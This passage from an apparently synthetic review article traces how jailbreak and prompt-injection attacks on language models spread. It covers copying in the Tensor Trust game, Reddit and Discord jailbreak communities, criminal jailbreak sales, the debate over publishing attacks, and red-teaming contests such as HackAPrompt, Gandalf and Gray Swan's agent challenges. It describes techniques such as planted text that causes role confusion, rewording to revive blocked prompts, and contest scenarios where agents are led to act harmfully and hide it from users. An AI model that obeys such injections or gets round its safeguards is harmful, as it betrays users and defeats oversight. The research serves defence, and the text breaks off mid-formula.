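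However, the game Tensor Trust is a weak test of whether reading attacks leads people to start attacking. Its players joined to attack one another, and most started attacking before anyone had attacked them. In an ordinary workplace, someone who finds a working attack in a security log might never have considered trying one.

Chen and colleagues also worked backwards from 300,092 attacks to find out whether each player had received the text before first using it.

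| Where the text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The player had received a related text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The player was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it, but the player had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Received texts succeeded four times as often as new ones. Many of the received texts had already succeeded before, so copiers benefited from earlier trial and error without repeating it, while the new texts included every failed draft. The difference therefore doesn't show that copiers were better attackers.

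The 23.2 per cent measures only the order of events, since a player might receive a text and then learn it from somewhere else. Other routes seem to have existed, because nearly 14 per cent of successes (the last row) used texts that were already in circulation but had not reached the player through an attack. Those players may have read the texts in the game's Discord chat or in the online communities discussed in the next section, or come up with the same wording independently.

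Some texts passed through several people. In 18 per cent of cases where a player received a text and later used it, the sender had also received it from someone else before using it. The longest chain ran through seven players.

### Repairing the defence

The same history helped players protect themselves. Chen and colleagues examined 12,531 breaches, counting only the first time each family of similar texts hijacked a given player. In most cases, the hijacked player didn't return to the game within a week. When they did, they changed their defence in 78 per cent of cases, tested the attack on their own account in 42 per cent, and used it against someone else in 45 per cent. These categories overlap because a player could do more than one of these things.

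To measure the effect of a repair, Chen and colleagues subtracted the change in attack success against other players from the change against the player who made the repair, because an attack might be becoming less effective against everyone. In 218 cases with attacks both before and after the repair, the success rate of similar attacks fell from 54 to 24 per cent against the repaired account and from 30 to 28 per cent against everyone else, a difference of 28 percentage points between the two falls. Their main estimate, which uses 203 cases with enough data and gives more weight to the more precise ones, is 24.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 36.

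Similar attacks still succeeded 55 per cent of the time against accounts that had not been repaired, so the improvement in repaired accounts probably wasn't just due to attackers losing interest or luck. But players chose when to repair and attackers chose whether to return, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would give. Five families of attacks also made up 45 per cent of the estimate's weight.

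Players' repairs seem to have blocked the attack they had seen more effectively than variations on it. The relative drop was 47.4 percentage points against the exact text that had caused the breach, but only 16.5 points against similar attacks, using a looser definition of "similar" than in the main analysis. A repair also didn't protect anyone else's account, where the copied attack might still work.

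### From the game to real attackers

Attacks in Tensor Trust differed from most real attacks in ways that probably increased copying. Attacking was allowed, the money was imaginary, and every target had a similar task. The models were early ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78 per cent of attacks on other players), with obvious weaknesses that the same text could exploit repeatedly. Above all, few real systems give potential attackers a complete list of successful attacks and their results.

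Toyer and colleagues tested how well players' attacks worked outside the game. They adapted three attacks that had already shown promise to get jokes about a politician from ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. All three chatbots refused a direct request. One attack worked reliably on all of them, while the other two did no better than a block of irrelevant text. Getting seriously dangerous answers took more manual work. A strategy could therefore transfer to real products, but often someone had to adapt the copied text.

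Some attackers have taken jailbreak prompts from public sources, rather than from attacks they had suffered, with no guarantee that the prompts still worked. In January 2025, Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried such prompts on its Gemini model, including one by a hacking group of the kind usually linked to a state. Fortune (2025) reported that one group tried several to get code for flooding a website with traffic. Google said its safeguards had restricted the content.

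Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a later case that looks more like the game. An attacker with links to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised, and Gemini refused. When the attacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players score by extracting a secret or forcing a set output, Gemini helped. The attacker "appeared to learn from this interaction" and used the same excuse for other tasks, including phishing. Success led to reuse here too, but the attacker reused an excuse rather than a fixed text, and was repeating their own success, not copying someone else's. The case therefore suggests that payoffs influence what attackers reuse, but it doesn't show that the attack spread between people.

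In the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, claiming to have permission was usually enough to get a model to comply, which suggests that many attackers have little need to copy anything elaborate. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) describes one attacker who met resistance and switched to a model without restrictions. Attackers' existing skill made a large difference to what they achieved once a model complied. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so more cautious attackers may behave differently.

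The game is therefore good evidence that people who are already attacking will pick out and reuse a method they have seen work, but much weaker evidence of how often they will do so. The 10 per cent figure depends on the game's rewards and attack history. Victims of indirect prompt injection are usually ordinary users with no interest in attacking anyone. Professional red teamers and bug hunters resemble the players more closely, because they read reports of successful attacks and try new ones as part of their job.

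### Attack logs as teaching material

Companies also record attacks and show them to the people they protect, in security dashboards and red-teaming reports. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a record could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without including the full text of the attack. Or the system could release the text only after the owner had changed the defence, much as security researchers often withhold the details of a software flaw until there is a fix. They present both ideas as hypotheses, and nobody has tested them yet.

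Hiding the text might prevent less copying than the headline figures suggest. Players who received near-misses went on to use related texts without copying the original, so a good description of a technique might be enough for an experienced attacker. Hiding the text could also slow down repairs, because many players ran the attack against their own account, which they could not have done with only a summary. Chen and colleagues propose letting owners test a received attack inside the security tool but not export it. They also suggest watching for very active accounts that reuse recently successful texts.

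An experiment could settle some of this by randomly assigning people to receive the full text of an attack, a summary, or the full text after a delay. The researchers would need to measure both how well each group repaired its defences and how often its members attacked someone else, because summarising or delaying the text might reduce copying but also leave more accounts open to attack.

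## Online communities and the dispute over publishing attacks

Tensor Trust gave its players a list of the attacks against them, with the result of each. People who attacked commercial chatbots had no such list, so they collected attacks on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and websites for sharing prompts. An attack could stay there long after its author lost interest, and strangers could rework it. Anyone could also find and use it, and practitioners, companies and researchers still disagree about whether people should publish attacks at all.

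### A year of shared prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this sharing in its first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. Three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

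Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. The researchers take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs, whose prompts might not work. Commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked. Their comments gave readers some of the information that Tensor Trust's attack history gave players, but less reliably, since a commenter might have asked a different question or used a different version of the model.

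A small core of 28 accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They posted nine prompts each on average, or about 250 in total, which was up to 18 per cent of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Fortune (2023) profiled another prolific author that April, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who saw a chatbot's refusal as a puzzle he could solve.

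A forum's size is a poor guide to how many of its members develop attacks. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, but the prompts they extracted came from only 183 accounts, about 1.4 per cent of members. The researchers missed some prompts because they looked for a standard format, but most members were probably there to read or copy prompts.

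### Families of prompts

Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. For every pair of prompts, a program counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and linked the pair if the prompts were similar enough. A second program then identified sets of prompts with many links among them. A cluster could therefore include prompts from people who had never met, and one person's prompts could appear in several clusters.

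About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. A typical small cluster involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people passed on what worked and let the rest disappear, but their tests only partly support this. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters drew an answer 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for a sample from the small clusters. The large clusters had a higher share of very effective prompts, with 27 per cent of those tested succeeding more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent from the small ones. Some very effective prompts never became popular, so chance and visibility must also have mattered.

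The history of the DAN persona shows how a crowd develops an attack. The original and its close variants first appear in the collection on 8 January 2023, in a single Reddit forum. A month later, variants were on other forums and on Discord. Another cluster of prompts combined several more tactics, and its prompts were on average more than twice as long as those in the first group. Jailbreaks in general grew longer during the year, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI released updated models.

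It is less clear that the additions helped. Among the 55 prompts the researchers tested from the large clusters, longer ones were not significantly more successful (correlation 0.156, p = 0.257). A sample of 55 could be too small to reveal a modest effect, but people may also have been copying passages that did nothing, since they had little reason to find out which parts of a working prompt were unnecessary.

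### From forums to a collection site

Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied between 62 and 100 per cent of each month's jailbreaks. From September onwards, more than 75 per cent came from websites. This was largely a move to one site, although Shen and colleagues describe it as a change in users' habits. Of the three websites they covered, one had no prompts dated after May 2023 and another had none after June.

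The change affected what people shared as well as where. Earlier jailbreaks had reached the websites last, on average 23 days after appearing on Reddit or Discord. By the autumn, users were packaging a prompt with a model and offering the two as a service, so visitors didn't have to copy or understand the prompt. The forums had become more of a place to advertise these services.

Other prompts stayed private for months. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the messages around it, the researchers found users asking one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Discord servers can require an invitation, and the study covered only six servers with dedicated channels for prompts, so it probably missed the most secretive groups.

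### How long the prompts kept working

To find out how long the shared prompts worked, the researchers tested them on three versions of GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions covering 13 uses that OpenAI prohibited, reviewed the questions by hand, and counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
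|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The rates without a jailbreak are high because the prohibited uses included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model often helped with anyway. The March version answered 5 per cent of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52 per cent with one.

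For most of the year, OpenAI's updates made little difference. Five jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. Then the November version blocked most of the collected jailbreaks, and users who included a well-known one became less likely to get an answer than users who asked directly. The model refused even to add one and one when the request came with an old jailbreak, which suggests that OpenAI had added something that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

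The protection was easy to get around, however. Small random changes to the wording raised the success rate of the best prompt from 47.7 to 85.7 per cent, and three prompts from the small clusters still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without any changes. These models are long obsolete, and an attacker would learn little about a current model from a 2023 prompt. But the study remains the best record of how well a large collection of public attacks worked after a developer's repairs.

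### Pliny the Liberator and his circle

Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker who attributes his success to intuition, has done more than most to organise this activity. VentureBeat reported that in May 2023 he started a Discord server, BASI, and invited other jailbreakers to pool their strategies against new models. His associate John V, whose background is in prompt engineering and computer vision, helped found it.

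Latent Space put the server's membership at 40,000 in December 2025, which presumably includes everyone who has joined and not left. If members posted attacks at the same rate as r/ChatGPTJailbreak members did in 2023, the server would have 500 to 600 contributors. The true number could be much higher or lower. For example, people who seek out a specialist server may be keener than the average Reddit user.

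BT6 is a much smaller group, with 28 members whom it calls operators. (The match with the 28 persistent accounts of 2023 is a coincidence.) BT6 vetted their skill and integrity before admitting them in two cohorts. Its promotional page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, compares the group to an elite military unit and describes Pliny as infamous for breaking every leading model within hours of its release. His quick success with GPT-4o fits that description, but BT6 lists its victories and not its failed attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

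The group's main principle is openness. Members are not interested in work whose data they cannot release, according to Latent Space, and Pliny and John V have turned down corporate contracts. Pliny publishes many of his prompts. He regards the restrictions on models as security theatre, because openly available models are nearly as capable as restricted ones and anyone can remove the open models' limits. He thinks safety work belongs in the systems around a model and in the physical world.

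Publishing so many attacks may also have changed the models. Pliny often puts a distinctive dividing line in his prompts, and Latent Space's hosts say that models have learned it so well that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If so, some developers have trained their models on his attacks along with other internet text, perhaps unintentionally. Such training could make a model more resistant or more susceptible, depending on whether the prompts appeared next to refusals or answers.

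### Pressure from Reddit and X

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb (2025) put its size at more than 229,000 users, about 17 times its membership two years earlier. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* also reported the ban and attributed it to Reddit's rule against interfering with normal use of the site. The forum's attacks were on other companies' models, so it isn't obvious how they broke this rule. Both outlets are small, and RoboRhythms mixed its report with opinion, calling the ban a power move. Their reports are good enough evidence that the ban took place, but not of Reddit's motives.

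It is also unclear where the members went. Some may have moved to Discord, where groups like Pliny's already existed, and others may have stopped. In the 2023 data, prompts that began on Discord took months to reach other platforms, so banning a public forum might slow the spread of new attacks. But the same delay would make it harder for developers to find and respond to the attacks.

The social network X changed its terms in the same month. In *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company announced that from 15 January 2026 users would be responsible for their prompts and the resulting outputs, and that it had added prohibitions on interfering with its services. The announcement didn't mention jailbreaking, but CryptoSlate compared the new terms with the 2024 terms in *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* and found that the definition of misuse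 now included bypassing the platform's controls through jailbreaking or prompt injection.

The clause covers attempts to get around X's own controls, such as those on its AI features. On a natural reading, it would not stop someone from posting a screenshot of another company's chatbot misbehaving, which hobbyists had been doing on the site since 2022. PiunikaWeb described the change as making jailbreaking a punishable offence, but breaking the terms is a breach of contract and not in itself a crime. The change gives X a clearer basis for acting against users who attack its own models.

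### Criminal users

Criminals also share jailbreaks, but they treat them more as products to sell. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, researchers at the security company Cato Networks describe someone who used the name Trim on a Russian-language forum. In March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial with six named methods for getting past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Another member replied in technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim was offering an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites, with the jailbreaks built in.

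Like a hobbyist's post, the tutorial was free, built the author's reputation and drew a reply from someone who had tried the methods. It may also have been advertising, since Trim offered the tool to the same audience, gave the first 50 testers free access and named partners who would help make money from it. Trim's costs were low because the tool ran on a Claude access key bought from an unofficial reseller for $4. People were already bundling jailbreaks with models in 2023, and Trim added a specific criminal use.

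This account doesn't show how well the tool worked or whether anyone paid for it. Trim claimed a 90 per cent success rate for one of the methods, but sellers have reason to exaggerate. The forum member's confirmation is weak evidence because a reader can't tell whether the member is independent of the seller.

Other reports describe plenty of offers of jailbreaks and illegal access to AI models. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes discussions and offers of jailbreaks for several Claude models. On 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, one forum member claimed to have extracted its system prompt and bypassed it. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* reported more than half a dozen services that advertised illegal access to AI models. Poison Claude's operator could see every prompt that customers sent,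 so a criminal who used a carefully guarded jailbreak there would have revealed it to the operator.

These researchers counted advertisements and posts, not sales, so the market may have many sellers but few buyers, and some sellers may be cheating their customers. Sophos found that criminals were exploring AI for fraud and deception, but that only a limited number had added generative AI to their toolkits. It also found that at least one group had advertised for a prompt engineer.

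Misuse is better documented than the trade in jailbreaks. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted over six months, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and people with political motives. However, a company can report only the misuse it detects. Attackers also needn't have bought a jailbreak, since the Cisco Talos logs suggest that claiming to have permission is often enough. Demand for jailbreaks probably comes mainly from people whose requests are too blatant for such a claim to work.

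### The bounty that Pliny refused

The dispute over publication extended to Anthropic's public challenge to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. Pliny declined to compete for a $30,000 bounty. Latent Space's account, which gives his side, lists complaints about interface faults, errors by the automated judge and changes to the criteria for success. He also wanted the contest data to be open.

The last demand matters to the others because, if Anthropic had released the entries and the judge's decisions, anyone could have checked whether the judge had wrongly rejected successful attacks. Without them, the public has to choose between the company's account and an angry contestant's. Pliny also objects in principle to a closed contest, in which outsiders supply ideas that only one company can use.

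Anthropic has understandable reasons for keeping such material confidential, since the entries would include attacks that defeated its safeguards, some with the dangerous answers they produced. A company can also use secret attacks to test later models, whereas a model may do well against a published attack only because the attack was in its training data. Confidential reports can still lead to public findings, as when Anthropic's researchers used jailbreaks from its bug bounty to measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers.

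Companies also have less admirable reasons for secrecy, and the events of June 2026 made them stronger. After a report of a jailbreak, a US government order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that has lost its newest products for more than two weeks may well prefer that nobody hears about the next jailbreak.

### The case for publishing

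Supporters of publication argue that defenders can't repair weaknesses they don't know about. Developers consulted hobbyists' collections in the first months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's update of November 2023 seems to have targeted attacks circulating in public. Publication also helps the many people who build products on someone else's model and will never see a confidential report to its developer.

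Opponents of publishing can reply that defenders learned slowly and learned little. Some of the attacks that OpenAI blocked in November had been public for most of the year, and small changes in wording made the best of them work again. A published prompt is one example of a weakness, and a developer can block it without removing the weakness. Players' repairs in Tensor Trust had the same limitation.

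This reply shows that publishing prompts is not enough to produce deeper repairs, but secrecy wouldn't produce them either. Researchers outside OpenAI were able to discover how shallow the November protection was because they had a large public collection of prompts to test it with.

Publication also lets people check claims, including attackers' own. Shen and colleagues tested popular jailbreak prompts and found that some made the model answer less often. The March version of GPT-3.5 answered 97 per cent of plain questions about political lobbying, but only 90 per cent when the researchers added a jailbreak. Trim's claimed 90 per cent and Pliny's claim that nobody had fully patched his jailbreaks are harder to assess, because outsiders don't have a full record of the attempts.

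Claims by governments and companies also need checking. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reckless response to reported problems had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic and Katie Moussouris considered the problem much less serious. Most people could not read the report behind the order, so they could not judge a dispute that had taken a widely used product offline.

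One answer is that a few trusted readers are enough to check a claim. An independent laboratory could examine the attack and publish its verdict. That would have helped in June, but it works only if the developer, the government and the public all trust the same laboratory. It also lets whoever holds the report choose who reads it, which people like Pliny object to.

### The case for withholding

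The simplest argument for withholding is that copying costs almost nothing. In Tensor Trust, players reused a tenth of the attacks that had beaten them within a week. A published jailbreak can also work on models its author never tried. The best prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had mostly been written for ChatGPT, yet they succeeded on Google's PaLM 2 and three smaller models more than 90 per cent of the time. (One of the smaller models, Dolly, hardly needed them, since it answered 86 per cent of the questions anyway.)

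Pliny answers that secrecy achieves little when openly available models are nearly as capable. Trim's methods partly support this, since the tutorial recommended other models for cases where Claude refused. But the product Trim built used Claude Opus for the most demanding work and a cheaper model for writing reports, so evidently the restricted model was still worth jailbreaking. Pliny's argument is stronger when the gap in capability between the two kinds of model is smaller, and that gap varies by task and from month to month.

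Supporters of publication can also point out that people can still use attacks that researchers withhold. The Discord users who kept their prompts off public platforms did so to continue using them. When a researcher withholds an attack that others have found independently, defenders lose the most.

The other main argument concerns repairs, which often come late or don't hold. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item based on an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that a security researcher working with a team at Carnegie Mellon University found seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock-market flotation, he tried one again with the same prompts, and it still worked. He also complains that Anthropic has not answered his messages about it. The charge is serious if he is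 right, but this is one man's account, and a prompt that fails most of the time can still succeed on a retry.

Shen and colleagues also reported their findings to four developers and a prompt-sharing site before publication. Only one of the developers had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. They released their collection anyway, reasoning that awareness of the problem mattered more than the risk of misuse.

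A rough calculation shows how much depends on the speed of repairs. If a jailbreak known only to a small group gains two users a day and works for 240 days, 480 people end up using it. If publishing it brings in 40 new users a day, the developer has to block it within 12 days to keep the total from exceeding 480. Publishing does less harm than withholding only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it speeds up the copying. In 2023 it didn't, as some prompts stayed public and effective for months. However, the calculation treats all users as equally dangerous, and the people in a secretive group may be far more dangerous than the thousands who try a published prompt out of curiosity.

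Slow repairs are another argument for publication. A company that knows an attack will stay secret can take its time, or mark the problem as resolved without checking. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline and publish when it expires. This is harder to do with language models, because a developer can make a jailbreak less likely to work but can't be sure that a new wording won't revive it, whereas a software maker can usually correct the faulty code and test that the flaw is gone. A deadline would still give the developer a reason to respond and set a date by which someone has to test the attack again.

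One compromise, like the one Chen and colleagues suggested for attack logs, is to describe the technique, the models it affected and how often it worked, without publishing the prompt itself. That would hinder beginners who need something to paste, but perhaps not experienced attackers. A description alone would not have satisfied Pliny or the researcher who retested Claude. The researcher had kept the original prompts and needed them to show that the repair had failed.

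## Competitions as training grounds

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may not know whether it ever worked, or on which model. A contest removes much of that doubt because the organisers choose the models, set a goal and tell players at once whether an attempt has reached it. A beginner can therefore try and revise dozens of times in an evening. In Tensor Trust, players attacked one another's defences, but in most other contests the organisers supply the targets, which lets them control how hard each one is.

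### A fixed goal and an instant score

HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest, ran in 2023 and returned in 2025. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the first edition, in which more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and the player had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead.

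A program can check a reply for an exact phrase immediately, while the player still remembers what they changed. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study had to produce a believable fake news story, so people had to grade the results.

Players could also fail without losing anything. They tried 560,161 prompts in a practice area, where 7.7 per cent worked. Of the 41,596 prompts they entered for points, 83.2 per cent worked. That figure may be inflated because each entry covered all ten challenges and players could resubmit old successes while they improved the rest. Players solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had believed their challenges were robust. Nobody solved the last one, which accepted only emojis.

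### One more defence at each level

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, is a simpler exercise with a much larger audience. A model has a secret password, which the player must extract and type in to reach the next level. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people had played the game since May 2023.

The researchers ran a special six-level version in October and November 2024. The model had no instruction to keep the password secret on the first level, and a short one on the second. The next three levels, in random order, each tested a further defence: a filter for certain words, a second model that checked the conversation, or a much longer and more detailed instruction. The final level combined all of these.

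Each level's description hinted at its defence, so players had less to work out from a refusal than someone attacking a commercial chatbot would. The middle levels differed in only one main respect, so players could also see that an approach that gets past a word filter may fail against a model that checks meaning.

The final level was far harder than the earlier ones. Everyone who reached it had beaten the three middle defences separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 per cent passed, depending on the model's task. When the researchers resubmitted players' last prompts to each of the middle defences, all three blocked the same prompt only 14.5 per cent of the time. The defences caught different attacks, so players who had beaten each one separately still needed a single attack that worked against them all at once.

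### Write-ups and failed attempts

After a contest, winners often explain what they did. The top three HackAPrompt teams wrote statements about their strategies, several winners became co-authors of the paper, and one wrote a blog post saying the contest had made him a better prompt engineer. These accounts put some of the winners' tacit knowledge in writing, although a winner may be wrong about which part of an attack made it work.

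The most useful accounts include failed attempts. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article for the security company Gray Swan, Croft interviewed Kameron, a player who competes as Clovis Mint. In one challenge, he had to plant text in a product description so that a shopping assistant would reveal its system prompt. His usual approach worked on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours varying the wording without success. He then started again with a harmless test of whether the model would mistake part of his planted text for a message from the user. It did, and he had a working attack about ten minutes later.

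Kameron concluded that a player who gets stuck should step back and look for a new approach. His account also shows why a harmless request can help diagnose a failed attack. The model might have refused because it recognised the planted text as data or because it objected to the request. Kameron could tell which by asking for something no model would object to, and the model's answer was a case of role confusion.

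Contest rules can delay this kind of sharing. In a small contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in 2025, Gray Swan forbade players to publish successful jailbreaks until 30 days after the contest ended. This prevents copying during the contest and gives the developer some time to respond, but players who failed have to wait a month to find out what they missed.

### Teams that attack and defend

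In a competition at SaTML, a 2024 conference on secure machine learning, teams could build defences as well as attack them, which gave them an inside view that players who only attack don't get. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 163 teams registered and 39 of them submitted 72 defences. Each defence had to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret, using a written instruction and, optionally, a filter program and a second model that edited the replies.

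The organisers accepted 44 of the defences. They tested whether each one still let the model answer ordinary questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything keeps its secret but is useless. The defending teams at SaTML therefore had to protect the secret while keeping the model useful, a trade-off that Gandalf's players don't have to think about.

In the attack phase, 65 teams held 137,063 conversations with the defended models. Only 35 teams extracted a secret, but together they broke every defence at least once. Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, finished in the top three for both defence and attack. Many attackers correctly assumed that other teams would build defences like their own. All three winning defences, for example, planted false secrets for the model to reveal. A team that had thought of this trick itself would know to doubt the first secret it extracted.

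This suggests that building a defence helps people attack, but it isn't proof. Teams that did well at both may have been stronger or had more time, and teams chose whether to take part in one phase or both.

### Flaws and one-off jailbreaks at DEF CON

The AI Village has run public events called Generative Red Team challenges at DEF CON in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the second, held in August 2024. The organisers told a packed session that the hackers would fail to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. They then gave the hackers little direction, hoping for creative and unexpected results.

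One winner described the experience in an article for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner first jailbroke the model by switching between languages and formats. The judges suggested improvements to the report, and the winner earned a first bounty after adding some statistics.

On the second day, the organisers added a higher level that rewarded flaws instead of single jailbreaks. A flaw was a way in which the model performed worse than claimed in its published description, or model card. For instance, according to the card, the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer in 20 is consistent with that claim, so a screenshot of a single bad answer is not enough to show a flaw. Ten bad answers in a random sample of 100 are much stronger evidence, because a model that refused exactly 95 per cent of such questions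 would give ten or more bad answers only about 3 per cent of the time.

The winner didn't understand the distinction at first and asked an organiser about it. The conversation led the winner to look instead for harmful uses that the model card didn't mention. The winner asked for summaries of laws that didn't exist, and the model readily invented their contents. The first report had eight such prompts. The judges replied that it had great potential but needed 20, so the winner wrote 12 more and took the grand prize for the best single submission. The organisers' side added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice.

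An automatic grader can show a player only that an attempt failed. Here the judges explained what was missing, and the player learned to measure a problem as well as find one. Teaching this way took people's time, and the article describes a player for whom it went well. It doesn't cover how players who never spoke to an organiser fared.

The organisers also began to require submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. This ruled out the kind of attack that had just earned the winner a bounty. Real attackers can use any language the model understands, so the rule steered players away from a genuine weakness.

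### Two thousand people against 22 agents

Later contests moved from chatbots to agents, models that can use tools to do things such as send email or make purchases. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest one with published results from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or roughly 3.4 per cent, got an agent to break its rules.

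The competition had 44 scenarios, released in four weekly waves. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and the player had to obtain another patient's records. Players could type to the agent directly or plant text in data that it would read. Every model eventually failed in every scenario.

Gray Swan later ran a contest on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, a player had to get the agent to do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, to give the user no sign of it in its final reply.

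| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per participant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 (practice area) | Over 2,800 people | 560,161 | About 200 | 7.7% |
| SaTML, 2024 (attack phase) | 65 teams | 137,063 | About 2,100 per team | 4.0% |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people | About 1.8 million | About 900 | 3.4% |
| Indirect injection contest | 464 people | 271,588 | About 585 | 3.2% |

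The rates are similar, but they come from different models, tasks and rules, and they depend on what the organisers count as an attempt. In the indirect injection contest, players could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Successes were 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives rates by type of attack, which average 12.7 per cent and must be based on a different count from the 3.4 per cent figure.

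The number of attempts per person varies. In Lakera's trial of Gandalf, players sent about 18 prompts each. Prize money may have kept people going for hundreds of attempts, or attracted people who were already persistent.

### The spread of skill among players

In September 2025, HackerOne, a bug bounty company, and Hack The Box, a security training site, held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Of the active players, about 98 per cent solved the introductory task and about 34 per cent solved the last one.

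The 98 per cent leaves out 287 registrants who solved nothing, because the researchers counted people as active only if they had solved at least one task. Some of the 287 may never have tried. Among everyone who registered, 42 per cent solved the introductory task and 15 per cent solved the last.

Half of the active players had their first success within about 20 minutes of opening a task, and the median one solved ten of the 11 tasks. The last task, which required several steps to reach private performance reviews, was hard even for strong players. The paper's counts imply that 123 players solved all ten of the other tasks, and that 72 of them (59 per cent) also solved the last one.

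Bozdemir and colleagues also conclude that it is easier to make a model misjudge something than to extract protected information. On average, players solved 82.5 per cent of the misjudgement tasks and 74.6 per cent of the extraction tasks. But there were only two misjudgement tasks, and the nine extraction tasks included the difficult last one. Without that task, the extraction average rises to about 80 per cent and most of the difference disappears.

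Other contests also had a small group of very strong players. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. They found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and four of those families each came from a single person.

These strong players can make success rates a misleading measure of difficulty. In the 2025 agent challenge, indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent, but Kameron, one of the best players, found indirect injections much harder. Both could be true if weaker players kept to direct attacks and left indirect ones to stronger players.

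It is also hard to tell how much players improved and how much the contests identified people who were already good. In the indirect injection contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same. Players could still have learned a good deal without raising the rate, because they may have moved on to harder scenarios as they improved, and the organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same target. None of these studies tested the same players on comparable tasks before and after a contest, which would be the obvious way to measure improvement.

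### Tactics that the scoring rewards

Players learn to do what earns points. In HackAPrompt, a successful prompt scored

d × (N − number of tokens), doubled if the target was ChatGPT

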